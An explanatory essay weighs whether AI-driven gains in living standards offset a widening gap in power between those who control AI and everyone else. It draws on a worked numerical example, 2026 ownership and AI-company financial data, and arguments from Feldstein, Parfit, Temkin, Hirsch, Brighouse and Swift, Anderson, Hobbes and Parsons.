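# Absolute and relative gains when AI raises living standards and widens the gap in power

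## The question, its terms and a worked example

Artificial intelligence (AI) may make almost everyone richer while giving the people who control it far more power than everyone else. Philosophers, economists and political scientists disagree about whether the added wealth would make up for the loss of standing. Most of their arguments come from older disputes about equality, property and rule by the wealthy. AI sharpens those disputes because it could do most human work, which might increase output many times over and leave nearly all of the gain with the owners of the machines.

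The worked example is an invented society of 1,000 people. Ten of them are the controllers, who own or direct the most capable AI systems and the machines those systems run. The other 990 are everyone else, whatever their income. Before AI, the society produces 100 units of goods and services a year, of which the controllers get 20 and everyone else gets 80. AI then raises output to 2,000 units, of which the controllers get 1,800 and everyone else gets 200. For simplicity, each group splits its income equally among its members, and a unit buys the same amount of ordinary goods before and after AI.

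| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total output | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times |
| Everyone else, together | 80 | 200 | 2.5 times |
| Controllers, together | 20 | 1,800 | 90 times |
| Everyone else's share of output | 80% | 10% | down 70 points |
| Income of one of the 990 | 0.081 | 0.202 | 2.5 times |
| Income of one controller | 2 | 180 | 90 times |

Nobody in this society is poorer than before. Of the 1,900 extra units, though, everyone else receives 120, or about 6%.

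### What the terms mean

An absolute gain is an improvement on what the same person had before, and each of the 990 has made a large one. Relative position is what a person has compared with what others have. By this measure the 990 are much worse off, because a controller's income has risen from about 25 times that of each of them to 891 times.

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Judged by income alone, the example qualifies, but only because of the equal split. The total would also be 200 if 90 people lost everything and the remaining 900 had 2.75 times their old income. Whether the example qualifies also depends on what "better off" covers. If having a say in how the society runs is part of a good life, then 990 people may have lost something that the table leaves out.

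A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Legal representation is a fairly pure example. Suppose the controllers and everyone else go to court over a river, each side spends a tenth of its income on lawyers, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Before AI, everyone else spends 8 and the controllers spend 2, so everyone else has an 80% chance of winning. After AI, everyone else spends 20 and the controllers spend 180, so everyone else's chance falls to 10% even though they buy two and a half times as much legal representation as before.

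How much that matters depends on how much of life resembles the lawsuit. One simple way to combine the two changes is to give positional goods a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and multiply 2.5 to the power (1 − *w*) by 1/8 to the power *w*. The 2.5 is the growth in ordinary goods, and the 1/8 is the fall from 80% to 10%. Everyone else comes out ahead if the product is above 1, which requires *w* to be below about 0.31. With a higher weight they come out behind, even though they still have 200 units. Many other formulas are possible, and people presumably differ in how much weight they would give to ordinary and positional goods.

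Power here means the ability to get one's way when others resist. The word can also mean the ability to do things, and in that sense AI makes all 1,000 people more powerful, because they can travel further, treat more illnesses and learn more. But two parties who want opposite things cannot both become better at prevailing over each other. Income is only a rough proxy for power. The 990 still outnumber the controllers by 99 to 1, which is a large advantage if votes settle the matter but a much smaller one if money determines how people vote. The example leaves out elections, police, armies and strikes, so it specifies the gap in income but only partly determines the gap in power.

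### Three complaints about being outranked

People who object to the gap in power often treat three complaints as one: that being outranked hurts, that the gap is wrong, and that it is dangerous.

People compare themselves with others, and those of low rank may feel shame or stress even when they have plenty to eat. Psychology and medicine can investigate this hurt. If the 990 never learned about the controllers' 1,800 units, or knew and did not mind, the complaint about it would lose most of its force.

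Someone who thinks the gap is wrong would still object even if people were content with it. On this view, nobody should stand so far above others or have so much power over them, even if he treats them kindly. People who hold this view disagree about why the gap is wrong. Some object to its size, others to how it arose, and others to the subordination it brings. Surveys of happiness could not settle this dispute, because it is about what people owe one another.

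The worry about danger is that controllers with nine-tenths of the output might later take back the 200 units, or rewrite the rules so that the 200 never grows. Someone can worry about this without objecting to inequality as such. A guarantee that the controllers could not break would remove much of the worry, so the argument is about whether such guarantees exist.

It is important to separate the complaints because people can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. A finding that low-ranked people have worse health would not show that the controllers will seize anyone's property, and a long history of confiscation would not show that inequality is unjust where everyone's property is safe. The complaints also have different remedies. If the controllers burned 1,700 of their 1,800 units every year, everyone else would be safer and perhaps less envious, but they would be no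 better fed.

### How far late 2026 resembles the example

Ownership is the closest match, at least in the United States, where the figures are good. The richest 1% of households, the same fraction of the population as the ten controllers, held 50.2% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The poorest half held 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's series of the same title for that group. wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich*, using Federal Reserve data, reported that the top 0.1%, about 137,000 households, had about $16.15 trillion in stocks and funds in the second quarter of 2026, while the bottom half had roughly $370 billion. That averages about $118 million per household in the top 0.1% and $5,400 in the bottom half.

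These holdings cover companies of every kind, and most of the households presumably direct no AI company. But AI has contributed a lot to the recent rise. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported estimates by economists at the bank Morgan Stanley that American household wealth grew by about $21 trillion in the two years to early 2026, and that directly held shares drove half of the increase. The bank's strategists expected AI-related companies to supply nearly 40% of the earnings growth of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, in 2026 and 2027. Some of this reaches ordinary families, since 56% of them owned stock in 2025, directly or through investment accounts, down from 58% three years earlier (ConsumerAffairs, *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*). Gains on paper can also vanish. In October 2026 a global selloff hit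 AI and technology shares, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026) described investors cutting their valuation of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

Anthropic published its accounts when it sold shares to the public that autumn. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It took in another $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The 2026 figures are interim, and companies normally publish interim figures unaudited. Despite this revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third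 quarter, and it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private, and its revenue figures are less certain because they don't come from published accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relied on an unnamed person for the quarterly figure in its headline, and OpenAI declined to comment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gave a yearly sales pace that had not changed in two months.

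These sums are small compared with those in the example. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or about $108 billion annualized, though this total is rough because the two companies count revenue differently. Morgan Stanley's economists put the yearly labour income of just the top fifth of American earners at $8.3 trillion, nearly 80 times as much. The controllers' 90% share of output is so far only a possibility, though investors may be partly paying for that possibility. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including all the shares it might yet have to issue, or roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

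Owning an AI company is different from directing it, so a list of who profits from AI would be a poor guide to who controls it. Anthropic is an unusually clear case. A single share with no economic rights gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects the majority of the board. The co-founders' ordinary shares, listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* with some stock options included, were worth about $141 billion at the offer price, or around 9% of the company on a full share count. Amazon and Google were due to hold 14.7% and 13.7% after the sale, all in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

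Contrary to what the example suggests, US income inequality narrowed slightly between 2022 and 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), the income of the median family, the one in the middle, rose 7% after inflation. The average fell 6% because incomes near the top went down. The wealth gap still widened. Median net worth rose 2% across all families, while CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* puts the increase among the richest tenth at 31%.

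This was not a Pareto improvement either. Median income fell among Black and Asian families, the median net worth of families headed by someone under 35 dropped 23%, and about a fifth of households were behind on debt payments, 7 percentage points more than in 2022. Still, 73% of adults said in 2025 that they were doing OK or living comfortably. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* (2026) called that share steady.

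AI deserves little of the credit or blame for this. The survey measures income for the year before each interview, so its income figures stop in 2024, when Anthropic took in less revenue all year than it now does in three days.

Evidence on wages is newer and thinner. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, saw little evidence of economy-wide job losses from AI and some evidence that young workers find it harder to enter certain occupations. He described one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and another in which a few firms keep most of the returns, and declined to predict either.

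Economists at the investment firm Apollo, whose work Lichtenberg also reported, compared pay across 321 occupations. In the 11 where people use AI most, real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points slower than in the jobs least exposed to it, with no significant change in employment. Growth was 10.7 points slower for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while the best-paid quarter saw no significant effect. Eleven occupations is a small sample, and something other than AI may have held back their pay since 2023. If the result holds up, some workers are missing out on an absolute gain while shareholders receive one, which is a worse outcome for those workers than the one in the example.

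The greatest difference is in output. The American economy grew by about 2.5% a year between the two surveys, and at that rate output would take about 120 years to rise twentyfold. The United States in late 2026 has an ownership pattern that could produce the example's split, but it does not yet have anything like the example's abundance. It is unclear whether that abundance will arrive, and whether today's leading AI companies would still be ahead if it did.

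### Four positions

Four positions on the example recur in the literature, and they do not line up neatly with the three complaints.

- Absolute gains are what matter, so a change that leaves everyone else with 2.5 times as much is a good one, however much the controllers get.
- Power is relative and wealth cannot replace it, so people whose share falls from 80% to 10% have lost something that the extra 120 units do not buy back.
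- People need a minimum share of power, or a cap on the largest share, and a gap that respects such a limit is acceptable.
- A power gap makes shared wealth insecure, because the 200 units last only as long as the controllers choose to let them.

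## The case that absolute gains are what matter

Each of the 990 in the worked example now has two and a half times their old income, so anyone who calls them losers needs to explain why. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made roughly this challenge to critics of AI wealth in January 2026. He was answering the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly everything will belong to the people who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily and worldwide.

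In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson argued that if AI can do every job, it can also supply everyone with food, clothing and any service they can think of. He asked why it would matter who owns the robots if people have every material thing they want.

Thompson thinks the remaining worry is about comparison. He grew up in a small town in Wisconsin, where flying at about the age of ten gave him some status because many of his friends had never flown. People now carry phones that the richest person alive fifty years ago could not have imagined, and they use them to look at strangers on private jets. They have more than before but feel poorer because they compare themselves with far more people. Thompson grants that this is human, but he doesn't think jealousy can justify what he calls "authoritarian capital controls".

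Thompson also doubts that work will disappear. Farming occupied 81% of the American population in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody had foreseen. He expects people to go on wanting art, company and podcasts from other people, and to go on competing for partners, who will not be impressed by mass-produced robot goods. With that last point he concedes that some goods will stay scarce however many robots there are. If AI ever became as capable as Trammell and Patel suppose, he would expect ideas about property to change too. But that is reassuring only if people other than the owners have enough power to change the rules, and he does not discuss what happens if the owners prefer the old ones. In a footnote, he says he is working hard to build up capital for his daughter, which makes sense if ownership might still matter.

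People who run AI companies make similar promises. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, wants the US government to send out "universal high income" checks. Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* quotes the promise that everyone could then have "whatever goods & services they want". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once wrote that he would rather hear how politicians will give everyone what billionaires have than how they will eliminate billionaires. In the same post, he claimed that nobody can raise the floor for very long without also raising the ceiling, as Attitude's *ChatGPT’s Sam Altman describes himself as ‘politically homeless’* reported.

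Altman does not rest his case on absolute gains alone. In *Our principles*, he promised a future in which everyone can have an excellent life, but he also promised to resist the concentration of power in a few hands (Altman, 2026). Six weeks later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist went further, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that a good future cannot be one where a few institutions control most of the capability and most of the gains (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). By that standard, the worked example is a bad future, no matter how much the 990 can afford. The view that only absolute gains matter comes instead from economists and philosophers.

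### The Pareto argument

Martin Feldstein, an economist who had been a top adviser to President Reagan, asked the readers of a policy magazine to imagine a small magic bird that gives each subscriber $1,000. The subscribers presumably had above-average incomes, so the gift would increase inequality. In The Public Interest's *Reducing poverty, not inequality* (1999), he wrote that it would still be wrong to find anything morally suspect in it. His argument runs as follows:

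1. A change is good if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.
2. When the incomes of the rich rise and nobody else's income falls, someone is better off and nobody is worse off.
3. So such a change is good, even if it widens the gap.

The argument starts with the Pareto principle, and Feldstein found it hard to see how anyone could disagree with it. He deliberately set aside other common defences of high incomes, such as that the rich save more, start new industries or give to charity, because he wanted to argue that extra income for the rich is good even if nobody else benefits.

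An opponent might attack the second step by saying that seeing the rich get richer makes her worse off. Feldstein called this person a "spiteful egalitarian" and dismissed her complaint by counting only material well-being when he asked whether anyone had lost.

Feldstein also objected to how economists measure inequality. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to about 1, when one person has everything. In the worked example it rises from 0.19 to 0.89. In *Income Inequality and Poverty*, he pointed out that anyone who sees such a rise as a deterioration is in effect giving negative weight to the extra income of the rich.

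Someone who thinks inequality is bad can still welcome the change, unless they look only at the Gini coefficient, which few people need to do. One common measure of welfare multiplies average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. An extra unit of income for the richest person raises this measure slightly, and an extra unit for the poorest raises it much more. In the worked example, the measure rises from 0.081 to 0.22.

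Critics at the time disputed Feldstein's facts. According to an article on the website of Global Policy Forum, they denied that every group of Americans had gained, and they blamed trade and technology for losses among blue-collar workers. The same objection could apply to AI in practice, but not to the worked example, which assumes that every one of the 990 has a higher income.

### Blinding the sighted

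Feldstein's opponent minds inequality because of how it makes her feel. Others believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, even when this has no effects. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) examines that belief in *Equality or Priority?* and calls the people who hold it Telic Egalitarians.

To isolate the belief, he imagined a divided world whose two halves don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. Since neither half affects the other, someone who prefers the second world because it is equal cannot appeal to envy or oppression, and has to say that the inequality itself makes the first world worse.

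If inequality is bad in itself, as Telic Egalitarians believe, then removing it must be good in one way, however it happens. Suppose some people can see and others are blind, and somebody destroys the eyes of the sighted without helping the blind. Nobody has gained anything, but a Telic Egalitarian has to say that something has improved, because the inequality has gone. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

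The objection is that blinding sighted people to make everyone equal would bring no gain at all, not that egalitarians want to do it. Nearly all egalitarians also care about well-being, and they would say that the harm vastly outweighs the gain in equality. The objection doesn't count against taking from some people to help others. Parfit also imagined a world where everyone is born a twin and one twin is always blind, and he was inclined to think that surgeons would be justified in moving one eye from each sighted baby to its blind twin.

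Egalitarians disagree about whether a society with half its people at 100 and half at 200 is better than one with everyone at 100. Parfit used the name Strong Egalitarians for those who might judge the unequal society worse overall, even though it is worse for nobody. Moderates judge it better overall. They reason that if nobody has lost, a large gap can only come from large gains at the top, and they think those gains outweigh the loss of equality. Moderates can still reject a society with half at 70 and half at 200, because there the gap comes partly from losses at the bottom. If income is all that counts, a Moderate has to accept the outcome in the worked example.

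Some Moderates think they escape the objection because they never recommend levelling down. Parfit (2012) disagreed, holding that a moral theory can give the right verdicts overall and still deserve rejection because it makes implausible claims about what counts in favour of an outcome.

Egalitarians can also avoid the levelling down objection by criticizing how a gap comes about, without claiming that the gap is bad in itself. They can say that the controllers took more than their fair share of something that belonged to everyone without having to see any good in blinding people. Parfit called people who hold this view Deontic Egalitarians and agreed that the objection does not apply to them. However, their view gives them no grounds to criticize inequality that nobody brought about unfairly. Parfit thought the levelling down objection had great force but was not decisive.

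### Can something be bad if it is bad for nobody?

Larry Temkin, a philosopher who believes that inequality is bad in itself, thinks the levelling down objection gets most of its force from an unstated premise. His paper *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* calls this premise the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. The Pareto argument draws on the same premise. So does an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the star Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain becomes rich, everyone who didn't pay still has what they had, and Nozick asks what anyone could complain about.

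Temkin's main counterexample concerns saints and sinners in the afterlife. In one version, the saints live well and the sinners live badly, as they deserve. In another, the saints live just as well, but mass murderers live even better than the saints. The second version is worse for nobody. Many people would still say something is wrong with it, and if they are right, the Slogan is false.

The economist and philosopher John Broome answered that the second version is bad for the saints, because suffering an injustice is itself bad for a person. Temkin objected that the saints might never hear about the sinners, or might be good enough to be happy for them. And if there were no saints, only murderers in bliss, it would be hard to say who the victim is. Broome replied that there would then be no injustice, because desert only concerns how people fare relative to one another. Temkin finds this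 implausible, since most people think that a punishment can be too harsh or too lenient regardless of what happens to anyone else.

He has another case that does not rely on desert. Suppose a generation uses up its resources and has children at once, instead of saving the resources and having children later. Its children are worse off than the later ones would have been. But they would never have existed if the generation had waited, so they can't complain that waiting would have been better for them. Most people still think the generation chose badly.

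These cases make it hard to treat "nobody is worse off" as the end of every argument about outcomes, but they don't show that there is anything good about blinding the sighted. Parfit thought the levelling-down objection was more convincing than the general premise and did not need its support, so someone could give up the Slogan and keep the objection. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. He would not blind anybody, because equality is not all that matters, but he adds that "it matters some." Readers who see nothing good in the blinding will probably not change their minds, and it is hard to think of an argument that would make them.

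### Priority to the worse off

People who take the objection seriously but still care especially about the poor can adopt what Parfit called the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. He compared this to climbers at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were below them. Similarly, help for a poor person is urgent because of how little she has, and it would be equally urgent if nobody had more.

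The Priority View gives the absolute position a more humane form than Feldstein's magic bird might suggest. In *Why We All Care About Inequality (But Are Loath to Admit It)*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2007) took Feldstein as an example of economists who dismiss questions of distribution. Milanovic claimed that it is internally inconsistent to worry about poverty and not about inequality, but the Priority View seems to be a consistent way to do so. It also permits redistribution, and Feldstein left room for that too. He noted that redistributive policies assume an extra $100 means less to a millionaire than to someone with an income of $10,000, though he added that many economists reject such comparisons.

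Suppose, as a rough illustration, that doubling a person's income counts for the same amount whoever that person is. This rule combines the idea that money does less for the rich with the idea that benefits to them matter less. In the worked example, everyone else then accounts for about 95% of the total value of the change, even though they receive only 6% of the extra units. Someone who holds the Priority View should therefore be very pleased that the 80 became 200.

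But she should not be satisfied with 200, because by the same rule, moving another 100 units from the controllers to everyone else would do about 700 times as much good as harm. The Pareto argument leaves this out because it compares the new society only with the old one, and not with other forms the new one could have taken. The philosopher John Rawls did make that comparison. On Parfit's reading, Rawls thought inequality unjust only if the worst-off group could have been better off without it. Altman's remark about floors and ceilings is an attempt to meet this test, since it implies that the 200 depends on the 1,800. That factual claim about incentives needs evidence. If the controllers would have built the same machines for 900, the other 900 could have gone to everyone else.

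Temkin, drawing on the philosopher Ingmar Persson, argues that the Priority View also doesn't fully escape the puzzle about outcomes that are bad for nobody. If an equally large benefit could go to either a rich person or a poor person, the Priority View counts the outcome as better if the poor person gets it, although she would gain no more from it than the rich person would. The extra goodness is not good for anybody in particular. This doesn't refute the view, but it means its supporters can't reject equality merely because it is an impersonal value.

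### The argument applied to the example

If the change distributes only income, the argument succeeds. A Strong Egalitarian, or someone who thinks the controllers got their share unfairly, could still object. But anyone who wants the old society back must hold that 990 people should live on 40% of what they now have.

The argument depends on the premise that nobody is worse off, which is no longer obvious if the change also takes away something everyone else cares about. In the lawsuit over the river, their chance of winning fell from 80% to 10%. It also becomes less clear what counts as levelling down. Suppose a fire destroys 1,750 of the controllers' 1,800 units. Judged by income, this is pure waste, since nobody gains. But everyone else would now have 200 units against the controllers' 50, and their chance of winning would be back at 80%. They would benefit from the fire, so the levelling-down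 objection would not apply to it.

Both writers left room for concerns about power. Feldstein restricted his version of the principle to material well-being. Parfit twice noted that inequality can put some people in the power of others, but each time he set this aside as an effect of inequality. He even thought demands for equality were most plausible when they were for equal legal and political standing. A defender of his objection in Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, complained that critics miss the point when they ask what happens if the newly rich seize control of the government, because the objection concerns only whether equality has value in itself. This is a fair reading of Parfit, but it means the objection doesn't address the worry about the newly rich seizing control.

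Defenders of absolute gains can probably reply best by counting the lost influence and arguing that people are still better off. Each of the 990 used to have about 1/1,240 of the society's income and now has 1/9,900. She could not get her way alone in either case, but two and a half times her old income could pay for medicine, education and free time. People do sometimes trade influence for money, as when a shopkeeper sells her shop and takes a better-paid job in a large firm. However, the 990 were not offered a choice, and people mostly exercise power in groups, so the fall in their combined share from 80% to 10% is more relevant.

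Whoever is right about that, the Pareto argument loses its main appeal under this reply, which is that it requires no weighing of gains against losses. If even a few dozen of the 990 care enough about positional goods to end up worse off, the change is not a Pareto improvement. It is then one of the policies that help some people and hurt others, and Feldstein said that judging those was difficult and was not his concern.

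## The case that power is relative and wealth cannot replace it

The 990 gained income and lost influence, and some people think that no amount of income could make up for the loss. Their case starts with the definition of power. In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), Thomas Hobbes listed the things that give a man power, among them strength, knowledge, riches, authority and friends. By that list, the 990 have become more powerful because they are richer. But Hobbes then noted that one man's power hinders another's. He concluded that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and that equal powers cancel out.

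If income is a rough stand-in for power, everyone else used to have 60 units more than the controllers, and now the controllers have 1,600 more than everyone else. To restore the old gap, everyone else's income would have to rise to 1,860 units, or the controllers' would have to fall to 140.

### Goods that growth cannot supply

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch applied a similar idea to consumption. Factories can produce more food and clothing every year, but not more beachfront or top jobs, which Hirsch called positional goods. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets Hirsch as meaning scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. A person's access to them depends on how her income ranks against other people's.

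Suppose the society auctions yearly leases on 100 lakeside plots, and everybody spends 5% of their income on them. Before AI, bids total 5 units, so a plot costs 0.05 and everyone else gets 80 plots. After AI, bids total 100 units, so a plot costs 1 and everyone else gets 10. Their income is 2.5 times what it was, but a plot costs 20 times as much because the price rises in proportion to total output.

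Hirsch thought growth would make this problem worse. Once people have enough food and clothing, they start to want good land and leading jobs, and they work harder and study longer to outdo one another. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen quotes Hirsch's best-known line: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better."

Hirsch's argument assumes, as Tyssedal notes, that people can't easily get good substitutes. An optimist could reply that AI will supply substitutes, such as artificial lakes. This reply works better for lakes than for leadership, because a society still has only one government even if its output grows twentyfold.

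### When cutting the top helps the bottom

In *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave the term a different meaning, the one that fits the lawyers in the lawsuit over the river. The supply of such goods can grow. Universities can award more degrees, for example, but each degree then helps its holder less in competing for jobs.

With such goods, one person's gain lowers the worth of what another person holds. Taking some away from those at the top can therefore help those at the bottom, even if nobody receives what was taken. The levelling-down objection does not apply here, just as it did not apply to the fire that destroyed most of the controllers' units. Even a person who cares only about how well off the poor are in absolute terms therefore has a reason to want equality. Freiman, a critic of the argument, still thought in *Priority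 and Position* (2014) that work along these lines offered the strongest available case for equality.

Tyssedal thinks the argument fails as a general claim. He imagines ten people competing for three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the education gap without changing anyone's rank leaves the same three people in the jobs. If all ten have exactly the same education, employers must choose some other way, and there are still only three good jobs.

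That is a good objection where only rank matters, but in the lawsuit over the river, the size of the gap matters too. If the controllers could spend only 20 units on lawyers instead of 180, everyone else's chance of winning would rise from 10% to 50%. The controllers' chance would fall by the same amount, since there is only one river to win, but 990 people would be more likely to keep their water.

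Brighouse and Swift did not claim that this settles what a society should do. They granted that inequality may leave some people worse off in one good but better off overall, in the abstract of an early draft that Harry Brighouse (2004) posted in *More on Positional Goods*. So anyone who says that wealth *cannot* replace power needs a further argument.

### Twice the votes and no power

Voting is the clearest case of how someone can gain more of something and still lose all the power it gave them. Suppose three blocs have 40, 30 and 30 votes in an assembly that decides by simple majority. Any two blocs can pass a law together and none can alone, so the largest has no advantage. Now suppose the blocs grow to 160, 60 and 60 votes. The smaller blocs have twice as many votes as before, but they can no longer affect any result because the largest bloc has a majority.

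The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, puts numbers on this:

1. List every combination of blocs that can win a vote.
2. In each combination, find the blocs whose departure would turn the win into a defeat.
3. Count how often this happens for each bloc, and divide by the total for all blocs.

If three blocs have 40, 30 and 30 votes, any two of them can win together, and so can all three. Each pair needs both its members, but the full group could lose any one bloc and still win. Each bloc is therefore needed in two winning combinations, so each has a third of the power. If the blocs have 160, 60 and 60 votes, the first can win alone, with either of the others, or with both. It is the only bloc needed in any of these four combinations, so it has all the power.

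| Votes of the three blocs | Votes needed to win | Shares of power (Banzhaf) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 30, 30 | 51 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 160, 60, 60 | 141 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 120, 60, 60 | 121 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 119, 60, 60 | 120 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The last two rows show what happens if somebody cancels some of the first bloc's votes. Cutting the bloc from 160 votes to 121 would change nothing, because it could still outvote the other two together. At 120 it can block any law but needs a partner to pass one. At 119 the other two can outvote it, and all three have equal power again. As Brighouse and Swift would predict, the smaller blocs gain power without gaining votes, but only if the cut is deep enough.

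Similarly, if one shareholder in a company has just over half of the votes, the others have no voting power on anything a simple majority decides, even if they buy more shares from one another.

The index leaves out what the blocs want. If the bloc with 160 votes shares the small blocs' tastes, the small blocs will get the laws they like, though they could not have passed them against its wishes. The example also assumes that a small group can hold many votes. If each of the 1,000 people in the worked example has one vote, the controllers have only ten, and they need some other way to prevail.

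### Standing as an equal

The argument so far concerns power as a means of winning things. Relational egalitarians, who think equality is about how people stand towards one another, object to the gap in power even where the weaker side loses nothing else. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians had worried too much about compensating people for bad luck. She thought they should aim for a society in which nobody dominates anybody else and citizens deal with one another as equals. Niko Kolodny argued in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a claim not to be set beneath others in a social hierarchy, including a hierarchy of power. On views like these, doubling a servant's wages does not remove the objection to the servant's subordinate position.

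Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, explains why growth can't fix unequal status among citizens. Some goods are merely sensitive to position. In Adam Smith's time, a labourer without a linen shirt would have been ashamed to appear in public, and in a very rich society he might need a cashmere one. Growth can help him, and so can a change in attitudes that makes shirts matter less. Other goods consist in having a certain position, such as first place in a race, where giving everyone a gold medal would not produce more winners. Cass argues that a person's status as a citizen is the second kind of good, because it consists in ranking above, below or level with other citizens.

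But everyone can have equal citizenship at once, unlike first place. It requires that nobody rank above anyone else, and wealth is only one of the things that affect this. Cass accepts that some economic inequality is compatible with equal citizenship, and notes that being poorer matters less if money buys only consumer goods and not political influence or far better schools. Smith thought great lords had once lost their power by spending their wealth on trinkets. If the controllers spent their 1,800 units on yachts, and the law kept their money out of politics and the courts, they might be 891 times as rich as their neighbours without ranking above them as citizens.

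This both strengthens and narrows the relational argument. If standing does not depend on income, then raising everyone else from 80 to 200 does not restore it, and the controllers' rise from 20 to 1,800 destroys it only if the money gives them command over other people. The objection is therefore to the power that wealth can bring, and anyone who makes it has to show that the wealth does bring that power.

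### Voters who grow rich while others decide

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described one way this could happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The successful candidates therefore approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering larger state handouts, and voters accept this because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe.

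Every voter in this story has as many votes as before, so their voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index is unchanged. But the voters have lost control over the options, because they can't choose a candidate whom the companies oppose and are left to choose between two sizes of handout. Receiving the handouts is poor evidence that voters have power, since nobody powerful opposes the handouts.

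Hadshar thinks such a future could turn into tyranny. But she says even an enlightened welfare state, with everyone materially well off, would be much less good than a future with proper representation and good ways of deliberating. Part of her objection is about results, since a small group with similar backgrounds may overlook what other people need. A defender of absolute gains could reply that oligarchs might decide well, but Anderson and Kolodny would object to the arrangement even if the decisions were excellent.

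The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast with evidence behind each step, but it shows that voters could lose most of their power without anyone cancelling an election or making them poorer.

### Can power grow for everyone at once?

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons complained in the 1950s and 1960s that critics of elites treated power as a fixed quantity, so that one group could have more only if another had less. He compared power to money. Just as banks can expand credit, a society whose members trust its institutions can become better at achieving shared goals. On this view, AI could make the whole society more powerful, including the 990.

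Hobbes gives this objection some support. *Power in the State of Nature* (1991) points out that he also defined power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. That definition does not require one person's gain to be another's loss. The *Elements* is also an early work, and Field (2014) argues that Hobbes's concept of political power changed between his early and late works.

Parsons and the early Hobbes can both be right, because Parsons describes the ability to do things and Hobbes describes the ability to prevail over others. A new antibiotic could save the people who control AI and everyone else, but the two sides in the dispute over the river cannot both win, even if both hire better lawyers.

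Hadshar makes a similar distinction. If AI let everyone do far more, she says, there might be no reason to worry about concentrated power. She worries because she expects the rich to have much better access to AI and to turn money into AI labour more efficiently than others can. An increase in ability changes the contest over the river only if some people gain more than others, in which case it favours them.

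Parsons's side still has two good replies. One is that greater ability can remove the conflict. If AI makes it cheap to turn seawater into fresh water, nobody needs to fight over the river. The same could happen with many things people now fight over, and this is probably the best reason to think abundance makes power matter less. Greater ability would not help with decisions that bind everyone, such as whether to go to war or which AI systems to build, because people who disagree about those can't each have their own outcome.

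The other reply is that power over someone depends partly on what that person needs. In a later passage reprinted in the course text *Module 5*, Hobbes wrote that a man's worth is the price others would give for the use of his power. An able general is worth a great deal in war and much less in peace. By the same reasoning, the controllers have less power over a woman who owns her house, her savings and a machine that grows her food. An absolute gain can make her more independent even if it never lets her outvote or outspend anybody. But this depends on the form of the gain. If her 0.2 units arrive each year as a payment from the controllers, she may depend on the controllers more than she did when she was poorer.

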